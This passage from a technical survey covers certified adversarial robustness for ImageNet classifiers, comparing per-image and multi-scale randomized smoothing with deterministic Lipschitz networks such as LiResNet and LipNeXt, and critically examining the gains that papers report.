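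Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, chose σ by maximizing the certified radius separately for each image. They keep the network fixed, start from the σ used in training, estimate the radius from noisy copies, and repeatedly move σ in the direction that increases it. In one of their examples σ fell from 0.5 to 0.368, and in another it rose from 0.25 to 0.423. They also fine-tuned networks with a separately optimized σ for each training image, for 30 epochs on ImageNet. The table gives their certified accuracies on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, in per cent:

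| Training | Choice of σ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | Fixed | 49.0 | 37.4 | 27.8 | 19.4 | 12.0 |
| Noise only | Per image | 53.6 | 42.0 | 30.4 | 23.4 | 14.6 |
| SmoothAdv | Fixed | 54.6 | 42.2 | 35.6 | 25.6 | 18.0 |
| SmoothAdv | Per image | 57.4 | 47.0 | 39.2 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| SmoothAdv, fine-tuned | Per image | 58.8 | 48.2 | 43.0 | 30.6 | 21.6 |

All five rows are envelopes. The per-image rows take the best result over several starting noise levels and several numbers of optimization steps, so the per-image methods had one more setting to tune than the others.

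The first version of the method ignored the attacker's influence on σ, and its certificates were invalid. A later version adds a memory of every image the classifier has processed, with its label and certified ball. When a new image arrives, the classifier compares it with the memory:

- If the new ball overlaps a stored ball with the same label, nothing changes.
- If the new image lies inside a stored ball with a different label, it takes the stored label, and its own ball shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
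- If the new image lies outside that ball but the two balls overlap, the new ball shrinks until they no longer do.

Two balls with different labels can then never overlap. No such overlap occurred in the experiments, so the memory changed none of the results. The accuracies in the table are therefore those of the standard formula at each image's optimized σ.

The guarantee is much weaker than an ordinary certificate because it depends on the order in which images arrive. The memory protects an image only after the classifier has processed the original. If an attacker submits an altered version first, the classifier may mislabel it, and will then give the original the same wrong label if the original lies inside the stored ball. Sun and colleagues add that the memory prevents the classifier from processing images in parallel.

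### How slowly σ may vary

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), who had pointed out the invalid certificates, proved in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that even a 1% change in σ does too much harm on large images.

The reason is that high-dimensional noise has a nearly constant length, which also made ordinary Gaussian noise a poor choice for double sampling. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the length is about 194 at σ = 0.5 and about 192 at σ = 0.495. A base classifier could return class A when a noisy copy lies more than 193 from the image x, and class B when it lies closer. Class A would then get about 99.7% of the votes at σ = 0.5, and class B would get about the same share at σ = 0.495, although the image is unchanged. Nobody would build such a classifier, but it cannot be ruled out from the vote share at x alone.

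In general, suppose that x has noise level σ₀, the perturbed image has a lower level σ₁, and each image consists of d values. Súkeník and colleagues proved that no certificate from p_A alone can cover the perturbed image if

log(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 · log(1 − p_A)/d.

For ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels, σ₁ must be at least 99.7% of σ₀ when p_A is 90%. When p_A is 99.993%, the highest value that 100,000 votes can establish, σ₁ must be at least 99.3% of σ₀. These limits apply even to a perturbation of length zero, and longer perturbations require σ₁ to be even closer to σ₀. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding limits are 97.3% and 94.5%.

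Súkeník and colleagues also worked out how to certify a σ that varies slowly enough. They require that

|log σ(x) − log σ(x′)| ≤ r · ‖x − x′‖

for any two images x and x′, with a small constant r. Within a distance R of x, σ then stays between σ(x)·e^(−rR) and σ(x)·e^(rR), and they prove that checking these two extremes is enough. Their σ grows with an image's average distance to its 20 nearest training images, on the theory that isolated images tend to lie far from a decision boundary.

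With r at 0.01 or 0.02, the method certified more CIFAR-10 images than a constant σ at the low noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, and generally fewer at 0.5. It could not run on ImageNet because it needs probabilities from a distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the image has values, and computing them becomes numerically unstable at that size. Even without this problem, the theory would let σ vary only slowly on ImageNet. Certifying a radius of 1 at a p_A of 99.9% would require σ to change by at most about 0.6% over that distance, and at that rate σ could double only over a distance of about 115.

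### Multi-scale smoothing: starting with the heaviest noise

Jeong and Shin used a few fixed noise levels in sequence (σ = 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 on ImageNet) rather than varying σ continuously. A single diffusion model can denoise at all of these levels, so the method needs no extra networks. The cascade starts at the highest level and returns any label that gets more than half the votes. Otherwise it moves to the next lower level, and it abstains if no level produces a majority.

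A certificate has to cover two ways of changing the answer. An attacker could overturn the vote at the level where the cascade stopped, which is the usual danger. The attacker could also give a wrong label a majority at one of the heavier levels, where the original image had none, and the cascade would then stop too early. Write σ_k for the level where the cascade stopped and p for the share of votes its answer received there. For every heavier level σ_j and every other label c, let q be the share of votes for c at that level. The certified radius is the smallest of

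σ_k · Φ⁻¹(p) and all the values σ_j · Φ⁻¹(1 − q).

In practice, p is a lower confidence bound and each q is an upper one. Suppose that at σ = 1.0 the correct label gets 45% of the votes and the strongest rival gets 30%. The cascade moves to σ = 0.5, where the correct label gets 95%. That vote alone would certify a radius of 0.5 × 1.64 = 0.82. But a shift of 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.52 could raise the rival to 50% at σ = 1.0, so the certified radius is only 0.52. If the rival had 45% at σ = 1.0, the radius would fall to 0.13. An attack that gives the correct label a majority at σ = 1.0 does not change the answer.

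At a heavier noise level, the classifier should therefore either predict the correct label or have no clear favourite. Jeong and Shin fine-tuned the diffusion model to encourage this. One loss term pulls predictions on denoised copies towards the correct label, except where the classifier is confidently wrong. For those cases, the method searches for two noisy copies of an image that get the same wrong label, and another loss term pushes one of the predictions away from that label.

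They tested the cascade on ImageNet with a ViT-B/16 classifier, using 10,000 noisy copies at each level. The results are in per cent, with a dash for radii above the sampling ceiling:

| Method | σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 0.25 | 78.8 | 61.4 | – | – | – |
| One level | 0.5 | 65.8 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 23.6 | – |
| One level | 1.0 | 30.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
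| Cascade | 0.25 to 1.0 | 69.0 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 14.6 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 0.25 to 1.0 | 72.5 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 14.1 |

Compared with σ = 1.0 alone, the cascade more than doubled clean accuracy and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 16.6 points. Its certified accuracy was still far below the envelope at radii 0.5 and 1. The small gain at radius 2 cannot come from the cascade itself, because with 10,000 copies σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.60, and only σ = 1.0 can reach 2.

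The cascade gets worse results at small radii because it accepts the first majority it finds at heavy noise, even a narrow or wrong one, without trying the lighter levels. A label with 60% of the votes at σ = 1.0 gets a radius of 0.25, even if it would have won 99.9% of the votes at σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.77. On CIFAR-10, the classifier gave a wrong label more than half the votes on 7.6% of images at σ = 1.0 alone and on 14.5% with the cascade.

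### Adaptive Randomized Smoothing: a mask from a first noisy look

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, let the image influence the noise by a different route, for attackers who may change every pixel value by a small amount. Certified ℓ∞ radii shrink as the number of pixels grows, so they use a first look at the image to decide which pixels matter:

1. Add noise of level σ₁ to the image. From this noisy copy, a network predicts a mask, a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
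2. Multiply the original image by the mask and add fresh noise. The more the mask removes, the weaker this noise can be.
3. Combine the two noisy versions in the weighted average with the least noise, and classify the result.

The mask depends on the image only through a noisy copy, so differential privacy can account for both uses of the image. The formula for combining their noise levels is the same one ADDS later used.

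For example, σ = 0.5 allows two looks at the image, each with a noise level of 0.71. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels, an attacker who may change each value by up to t can move the masked image only half as far in ℓ2 distance as the full image. The second look then needs only half the noise, 0.35. In the weighted average, the kept pixels have a noise level of 0.32, compared with 0.5 in ordinary smoothing, and the certified radius for a given vote is the same. This reduction in noise does not carry over to ℓ2 attackers, who can concentrate their whole change on the pixels that the mask keeps.

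The gains on ImageNet were small. With a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 (a quarter of a grey level) rose from 48.9% to 50.5%. At σ = 1.0 and a radius of 0.005, it rose from 21.7% to 23.1%. Training only the mask network, with the classifier fixed, left certified accuracy about the same.

Masking helped far more where most of the picture was irrelevant. When the task was to tell whether the mouth in a face photograph was slightly open, masking raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.004 from 45.0% to 79.3% at σ = 0.5. Less of a typical picture is probably safe to ignore when a network must distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In a CIFAR-10 test, the second look and the mask network roughly doubled certification time, from 12 to 26 seconds per image.

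### Dual Randomized Smoothing: certifying the choice of σ

Sun and colleagues return to ℓ2 attacks and choose σ directly. Their theorem requires only that σ stay constant near the image x. If σ is constant within a distance R_σ of x, and the vote at that σ certifies a radius R_c, the label is guaranteed not to change within the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

They contrast this with the limits that Súkeník and colleagues found, and attribute the greater freedom to a proof based on Lipschitz constants. It matters more that σ is locally constant, because once x and x + δ have the same σ, the original theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers them too. The hard part is proving that σ is constant. Sun and colleagues do this with a second smoothed classifier, much as ACES certifies its choice between two networks.

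This second classifier, the estimator, labels an image with a noise level instead of an object. For ImageNet the options were 0.5 and 1.0. The procedure for one image is:

1. Make noisy copies at a fixed level of 1.0, denoise each in one step, and let the estimator vote for a σ on each copy.
2. Apply CERTIFY to this vote. The result is a choice of σ and the radius R_σ within which the choice cannot change.
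3. Make noisy copies at the chosen σ, denoise and classify them, and apply CERTIFY again to get a label and the radius R_c.
4. Return the label with the smaller radius.

As in ACES, each certificate gets half the permitted failure probability, which barely reduces the radius. With 100,000 samples, σ = 1.0 and a bound on p_A of about 99%, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

The following invented example shows how the two votes interact, with all shares taken as lower confidence bounds:

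| Image | Chosen σ | Vote for that σ | R_σ | Vote for the label | R_c | Final radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 93.3% | 1.50 | 97.7% | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 97.7% | 2.00 | 84.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| In between | 0.5 | 60.0% | 0.25 | 99.4% | 1.26 | 0.25 |

The estimator does not reduce the certified radius on the hard image. On the last image, the classifier predicts the label with near certainty, but the estimator does not clearly favor either noise level, and the radius drops to a fifth of the one certified with σ = 0.5 alone.

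To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues first certify the training images at every candidate level, using only 100 noisy copies each. For ImageNet, this took 128 graphics cards about 42 hours. They then convert the radii into target probabilities proportional to e^radius, so that a wrong choice is penalized more when it would reduce the radius more. If an image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at three levels, the middle level gets a target of 71%. With radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 36%, because choosing a neighbouring level would reduce the radius only slightly. A consistency penalty like the one Jeong and Shin introduced in 2020 makes the estimator's votes agree more often, which enlarges R_σ. The object classifier is then fine-tuned briefly on denoised images at the chosen noise levels.

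### What the ImageNet gains amount to

Sun and colleagues report advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The baseline is the cascade of Jeong and Shin, and the gains are relative. In percentage points they are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8. All rows below use a BEiT classifier with 305 million parameters and 10,000 noisy copies per vote, with results in per cent:

| Method | σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
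|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level, no fine-tuning | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| One level, no fine-tuning | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 0.5 and 1.0 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, no fine-tuning | 0.5 and 1.0 | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 0.5 and 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

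The headline figures omit radius 2, where the dual method trails the cascade by 8.2 points. They also omit the comparison with a fixed σ of 0.5, which certifies more images than the dual method at every radius up to 1.5 without any fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues published even higher results for the same fixed-σ pipeline, 67.8% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1. The dual method covers a wider range of radii than σ = 0.5, which cannot reach radius 2 with 10,000 copies, and it certifies more images than σ = 1.0 at radii up to 1.5. But on ImageNet it stays below the envelope at every radius in the table, although choosing σ per image was supposed to match or beat the envelope.

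The dual method beat the cascade at three radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but only after its classifier was fine-tuned, which raised its results by 5.6 to 7.6 points. Without fine-tuning, it was slightly behind at all three radii. The cascade used a fine-tuned denoiser instead, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how each method chooses σ.

The certificates explain why the cascade leads at large radii and the dual method at small ones. To certify radius 2 at σ = 1.0, the dual method needs 97.7% of the votes on the label and 97.7% of the votes on the choice of σ. The cascade starts at σ = 1.0, with no higher noise level to rule out first, so it keeps everything that σ = 1.0 certifies. At small radii the cascade does worse because it accepts weak or wrong majorities at σ = 1.0, which the dual method's estimator can avoid by choosing σ = 0.5.

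Dual smoothing took 22.58 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image on one RTX 4090 graphics card, 60% longer than the 14.07 seconds needed with a single noise level. The cascade averaged 20.21 seconds and took up to 42 seconds when it had to run all three levels. Dual smoothing probably adds more than 60% on ImageNet, because the second vote also needs 10,000 runs of a much larger diffusion model.

Giving the estimator more noise levels to choose from does not help. On CIFAR-10, without fine-tuning, the dual method certified 25.9% of images at radius 1.0 when it chose between σ = 0.25 and 0.5, compared with 28.6% for a fixed σ of 0.5. Adding σ = 1.0 to the choices lowered the dual method's result to 19.9%, and adding 0.75 as well lowered it to 15.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that more options make the best σ harder to estimate and the choice harder to certify.

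## Certificates without random sampling: Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, 2023 to 2026

All the ImageNet certificates described so far come from a vote over noisy copies of an image. A Lipschitz network gives both the label and a certified radius from a single run on the clean image, if its Lipschitz constant is known. This constant is the most the network's output can change per unit of change in the input. The certificate is deterministic, so it holds with certainty instead of 99.9% confidence. Researchers had built such networks for small images for years, but the first one for ImageNet appeared in 2023.

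### A radius from one run of the network

A network gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. A perturbation δ changes the list of scores by a vector of length at most L‖δ‖. The label changes only if the margin, the winner's lead over its closest rival, falls to zero. A change of fixed length does the most damage if it lowers the winner's score by L‖δ‖/√2 and raises the rival's by the same amount, which reduces the margin by √2 · L‖δ‖. The label is therefore safe for every perturbation shorter than

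radius = margin / (√2 · L).

If the two leading scores are 3.0 and 1.0, the margin is 2.0. The certified radius is then 1.41 if the Lipschitz constant L is 1, but 0.141 if L is 10. A large margin therefore certifies only a small radius when L is large enough. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of work on these networks, illustrates this with a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

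Brau and colleagues point out that randomized smoothing follows the same logic. The noise determines its Lipschitz constant, but its vote shares have to be estimated by sampling. A Lipschitz network computes its scores exactly, and its constant has to come from its layers.

### Why the bounds were useless on large networks

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves two rules that together bound the Lipschitz constant of a whole network. The constant of a composition of two functions is at most the product of their constants, and the constant of their sum is at most the sum of their constants.

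The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most is usually not the one that the next layer stretches most. For example, one layer might double the first of two values and halve the second, and the next layer might do the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1. With 20 such layers, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is about a million times too small.

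The bound is exact if every layer is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without stretching or shrinking it. Several teams built such convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but keeping the layers orthogonal takes extra computation and memory at every training step. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports that these networks did not easily fit into memory with images of 224 by 224 pixels, and that the team lacked the resources to train them to completion.

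Residual blocks made the bound even looser. Most modern image networks consist of blocks of the form r(x) = x + g(x), where g is a small network of two or three layers. The sum rule bounds the block's Lipschitz constant by 1 + K, where K is the constant of g. This bound is exact only if some change in x produces the largest possible change in g(x), in the same direction. But two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. If K = 1 and the two changes are always perpendicular, the block stretches a change by at most √2, while the bound is 2. Over 12 blocks, the bound is 4,096 and the true constant is at most 64.

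Training can force the bound down, but the network then underfits, doing poorly even on its training images. Hu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.141), the usual test radius for Lipschitz networks. With six blocks, a plain convolutional network certified 64.0% of images and a conventional residual network certified 60.3%. With 12 blocks, the plain network fell to 59.2% and the residual one to 60.0%. With 18, the plain network did not train at all. Ordinary image classifiers get much of their accuracy from depth, but adding depth did not improve these networks.

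### LiResNet: residual blocks with an exact constant

The solution of Hu and colleagues was to remove the nonlinear parts from the residual branch. A block of their LiResNet (linear residual network) is

r(x) = x + Conv(x),

with a single convolution and nothing else. Adding x to a convolution of x is itself a convolution, whose kernel has an extra 1 at the centre for each channel. So the sum rule is no longer needed, and one can measure the constant of the merged convolution directly with the power method. This applies the convolution and its transpose to a random input again and again, rescaling the result each time. The input turns towards the direction that the convolution stretches most, and the measured stretch approaches the Lipschitz constant.

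Each block is followed by the MinMax activation, which groups values into pairs and sorts each pair. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and discards less information than ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The merged convolution could also be trained directly, but gradients pass more easily through a deep network when it is written as x + Conv(x). In the same CIFAR-10 test, LiResNet improved with depth, from 65.5% with six blocks to 66.3% with 12 and 66.6% with 18.

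The other obstacle was the number of classes. Hu and colleagues built on GloRo, a training method from 2021 that adds an artificial "not certified" class. GloRo takes each rival class's score, adds the largest gain that class could make within the target radius ε, and gives the highest total to the artificial class. Training against the artificial class therefore pushes back only the top rival, and another may then take its place. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the top rival changed between consecutive passes through the data for more than 30% of images during the first 100 passes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it changed for about 10%.

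Their loss, EMMA (efficient margin maximization), acts on all rivals at once. Write f_y for the score of the correct class, f_i for a rival's score, and K_i for the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two. The loss is

−log( exp(f_y) / Σ_i exp(f_i + ε_i · K_i) ),

where the sum includes the correct class with no addition. For each rival, ε_i is the radius already certified against it, (f_y − f_i)/K_i, but never less than 0 or more than ε.

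Suppose the correct class scores 3.0, every K_i is 10 and ε is 0.141. A rival at 2.0 has a certified radius of 0.1, so it enters the loss at 2.0 + 0.1 · 10 = 3.0, level with the correct class. A rival at 0 is already far enough away. It enters at only 1.41 and has less effect. A rival at 3.5 is ahead, gets no addition, and the loss treats it as an ordinary misclassification. EMMA therefore works on correct labels first and asks for a larger radius as the network improves. (Training treats ε_i as a constant. Otherwise the rival at 2.0 would always enter at exactly f_y, and its own score would drop out of the loss.)

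Compared with an earlier GloRo loss, EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than one point on Tiny-ImageNet. This is consistent with EMMA helping more when there are more classes, but there is no such comparison for ImageNet.

Hu and colleagues trained a LiResNet with 12 blocks and 86 million parameters on ImageNet for 400 epochs, using eight A100 graphics cards. It had a clean accuracy of 45.6% and a certified accuracy of 35.0% at radius 0.141. These were the first deterministic certified results on ImageNet, and the first certified results of any kind on all 50,000 validation images. Certifying those images took less than a minute.

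A radius of 0.141 is so small that a perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than a tenth of a grey level. PixelDP had reached 40% at radius 0.2 in 2018, so the first deterministic result was weaker than the first probabilistic one.

Lipschitz networks also continued to lose accuracy as the number of classes grew. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets for radius 1 on subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes. Going from 100 classes to all 1,000 lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network by about 10 points, while the clean and certified accuracy of the robust network both fell by about 30. They suggest that a robust network has to keep a gap of twice the radius between every pair of classes, which gets harder as the classes get closer together. Some of the loss may come from the benchmark, since many ImageNet photographs show several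 objects but have only one label.

### LipNeXt: two billion parameters

The next ImageNet results came from LiResNet++ in 2024 and BRONet in 2025. LiResNet++ added images generated by a diffusion model to its training data. BRONet builds each layer from a reflection, which is orthogonal for any parameter values, and applies it to the frequencies of the feature map instead of its pixels. Both networks have fewer than 90 million parameters.

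Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, a paper from the same group as LiResNet, set out to make the networks much larger. Earlier orthogonal networks store ordinary parameters and compute an orthogonal matrix from them during every training step, which is expensive. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix X itself and changes it only in ways that keep it orthogonal:

X_new = X · exp(A).

Here A comes from the gradient and is skew-symmetric, so swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. The exponential of such a matrix is a rotation. In two dimensions, with entries −θ and θ off the diagonal, exp(A) is a rotation by θ. Each training step therefore turns the matrix a little without stretching it.

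Computing a matrix exponential is slow, but large networks train with small steps, and for a small A the first terms of the series are enough:

exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2.

For a two-dimensional rotation by 0.03 radians, this approximation changes lengths by about one part in ten million. LipNeXt adds a third or fourth term for larger steps and computes the exact exponential for the largest ones. To stop small errors from building up, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

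These updates work for square matrices but not for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. An orthogonal matrix can mix the channels at one position in the image, but something else has to carry information between positions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. (The proof assumes that the image wraps around at its edges.) A kernel that averages two neighbours, for example, wipes out a pattern of alternating +1 and −1. A kernel with one nonzero entry of 1 only moves the channel sideways or up and down, so that is what LipNeXt does. A block works as follows:

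1. Add a learned value for each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels at each position with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move a sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and as many to the right, up and down. Leave the other three quarters in place.
4. Undo R, apply another orthogonal matrix M, and add a constant to each channel.
5. Take the absolute value of a share β of the channels, normally three quarters, and leave the rest unchanged.

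Because R mixes the channels before the shift, each block can move a different combination of features. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, certified accuracy fell from 73.2% to 53.6% without shifts and to 67.4% when all channels were shifted. The last step is an activation called β-Abs. With β at one half, it can reproduce MinMax, since the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the absolute value of their difference. A larger β makes the network more nonlinear.

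None of these operations has a Lipschitz constant above 1, and the forward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications. LipNeXt can therefore train in bfloat16, a compact number format that graphics cards process quickly. LiResNet's numbers sometimes overflowed in this format, and BRONet's frequency transforms need more precision. On eight H100 graphics cards, an epoch on ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million.

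The table gives, in per cent, the ImageNet results that Hu and colleagues list. They trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so each certified accuracy has its own clean accuracy. A dash means no result exists.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, for 0.141 | Certified at 0.141 | Clean, for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
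| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

(The LiResNet paper itself gives 86 million parameters for the network with 35.0%.)

Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt gains 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at radius 0.141. The first gain is over LiResNet, the only earlier network with a result at radius 1. At radius 0.141, LipNeXt beats BRONet with generated images by only 0.5 points, and it has more than 20 times as many parameters. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so it might also improve with them. It clearly leads in clean accuracy, which at radius 1 is more than double LiResNet's.

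LipNeXt's certified accuracy continued to improve with model size, mostly through added width. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, increasing the number of channels from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with 16 times as many parameters. Increasing the number of blocks from eight to 64 raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but using 128 blocks gave no further improvement. On all 1,000 classes, doubling the number of parameters from one to two billion added 1.3 percentage points at radius 1.

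### Accuracy, certainty and cost compared with smoothing

Radius 1 is the only radius at which Lipschitz networks and smoothed classifiers both have published ImageNet results. Papers on smoothing rarely report radius 0.141, but a smoothed classifier's certified accuracy at that radius must lie between its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and its clean accuracy. For smoothed classifiers, the table gives these ranges at σ = 0.25 and the radius 1 accuracies at σ = 0.5. All accuracies are percentages.

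| Classifier | Certified at 0.141 | Clean, for radius 1 | Certified at 1 | Network runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise, 2019 | 49 to 67 | 57 | 37 | 100,000 |
| One-step diffusion denoising, 2022 | 71.1 to 82.8 | 77.1 | 54.3 | 20,000 |
| DensePure, 2022 | 77.8 to 84.0 | 80.2 | 67.0 | 4.4 million |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters, 2026 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 | 1 |

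LipNeXt is about 15 points behind the ResNet-50 of 2019 at radius 1, and nearly 45 behind DensePure. Its score at radius 0.141 is lower than the ResNet-50's at radius 0.5. The smoothed classifiers were scored on only 500 or 1,000 images, but gaps of this size are not sampling error. Extra training data explains part of the two diffusion methods' lead, but the ResNet-50 had no extra data. Making LipNeXt larger does not look like a way to catch up either. At 1.3 points per doubling in size, it would need about 11 more doublings, to some four trillion parameters, to match the ResNet-50's 37% at radius 1, though this is a crude extrapolation from two networks.

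The gap probably exists mainly because smoothing works with any base classifier, including a pre-trained BEiT. A Lipschitz network has to satisfy its constraint in every layer, so it can't reuse such a model and has to be trained from scratch.

In return, a Lipschitz network's certificates have no failure probability. Smoothing usually permits a failure rate of up to 0.1%, or about 50 false certificates over 50,000 images, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable for some uses in security and finance. The sampling ceiling depends on α^(1/n), where α is the permitted failure rate and n is the number of samples. The number of samples needed for the same ceiling therefore grows logarithmically as the permitted failure rate falls, not exponentially as they write. Going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples. With the usual 100,000 samples, the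 stricter rate would lower the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, so smoothing can make a false certificate extremely unlikely with little loss, though it cannot rule one out.

The difference in computing time is far harder to make up. LiResNet certifies the validation set in under a minute, or about a millisecond per image. The smoothed ResNet-50 took 110 seconds per image in 2019, and DensePure would take around 61 hours per image at the speed measured for DiffSmooth. The hardware differed, but the ratio of about 100,000 between the first two is consistent with the number of runs. Smoothing also needs many noisy copies just to predict a label, while a Lipschitz network predicts as fast as an ordinary network of its size. Smoothing with a diffusion model is far too slow today for a system that has to certify each image as it arrives, but a Lipschitz network is feasible if a small radius is enough.

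### What the guarantee rests on, and what is still missing

A deterministic certificate can be wrong if the computed value of L is too low, and Brau and colleagues list several ways this can happen. The power method, which LiResNet uses, approaches the true constant from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and every radius too large. They recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. Rounding errors can also make L too low. They cite a team that examined GloRo's reference code and built a network that the code reported as certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius.

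They raise a similar concern about LipNeXt, because its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process, and small errors multiply through the layers. If each of 32 blocks had a constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the product would be 1.033 and all the certified radii would be about 3% too large. The accuracies in the table would hardly change, but the stated radii would not be proven.

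Brau and colleagues describe what Lipschitz networks still lack, though they do not measure the accuracy gap to smoothing on ImageNet. The most important missing component is attention, the operation at the core of transformers such as BEiT. Attention computes its weights from products of the input with itself, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows, and it therefore has no Lipschitz constant. Substitutes with a Lipschitz constant exist, but as far as Brau and colleagues know, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. In the LiResNet experiments on CIFAR-10, the best transformer-like network without true attention reached a certified accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 66.9% for LiResNet.

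Researchers also don't know how to update convolution kernels while keeping them orthogonal, so LipNeXt relies on shifts. More training data helps, but with diminishing returns. The review cites a study on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

Theory does not suggest that the Lipschitz constraint is the obstacle. According to the review, residual networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with that constant as closely as desired, at least if the function has a single output. The question is open for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier with 1,000 classes. A better Lipschitz classifier for ImageNet may well exist, and the difficulty is finding it by training.

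### HyCAS: a hybrid with doubtful comparisons

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method called HyCAS. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, as in smoothing, and replaces the network's convolutions with blocks of limited Lipschitz constant. Each block takes a weighted average of the outputs of three versions of a convolution. One removes high frequencies, one is an ordinary convolution scaled down to a Lipschitz constant of 1, and one uses random filters. Each version multiplies its output by a random mask with values between 0 and 1 and adds the result back, which can at most double a change in the input.

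Dhar and colleagues derive a certificate from this. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, each score changes by at most 2‖δ‖ and the margin by at most 4‖δ‖, so the certified radius is a quarter of the margin. But they prove the bound only for a single block. They state that a stack of blocks also has a constant of at most 2, while the product rule gives a bound that doubles with every block and reaches 1,024 after ten. In addition, the certificate applies to scores averaged over the random masks and filters, and estimating these averages requires repeated sampling.

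HyCAS has a reported certified accuracy on ImageNet of 55.6% at radius 0.5, 41.1% at 1, 32.7% at 1.5 and 24.8% at 2. The baselines are plain randomized smoothing, three of its variants (including Adaptive Randomized Smoothing), and two Lipschitz networks, LOT and SLL. HyCAS beats the best of these by about two to three points at each radius. The comparison omits diffusion methods, LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt. Even SmoothAdv, from 2019, does better than HyCAS at all four radii, with 56%, 43%, 37% and 27%.

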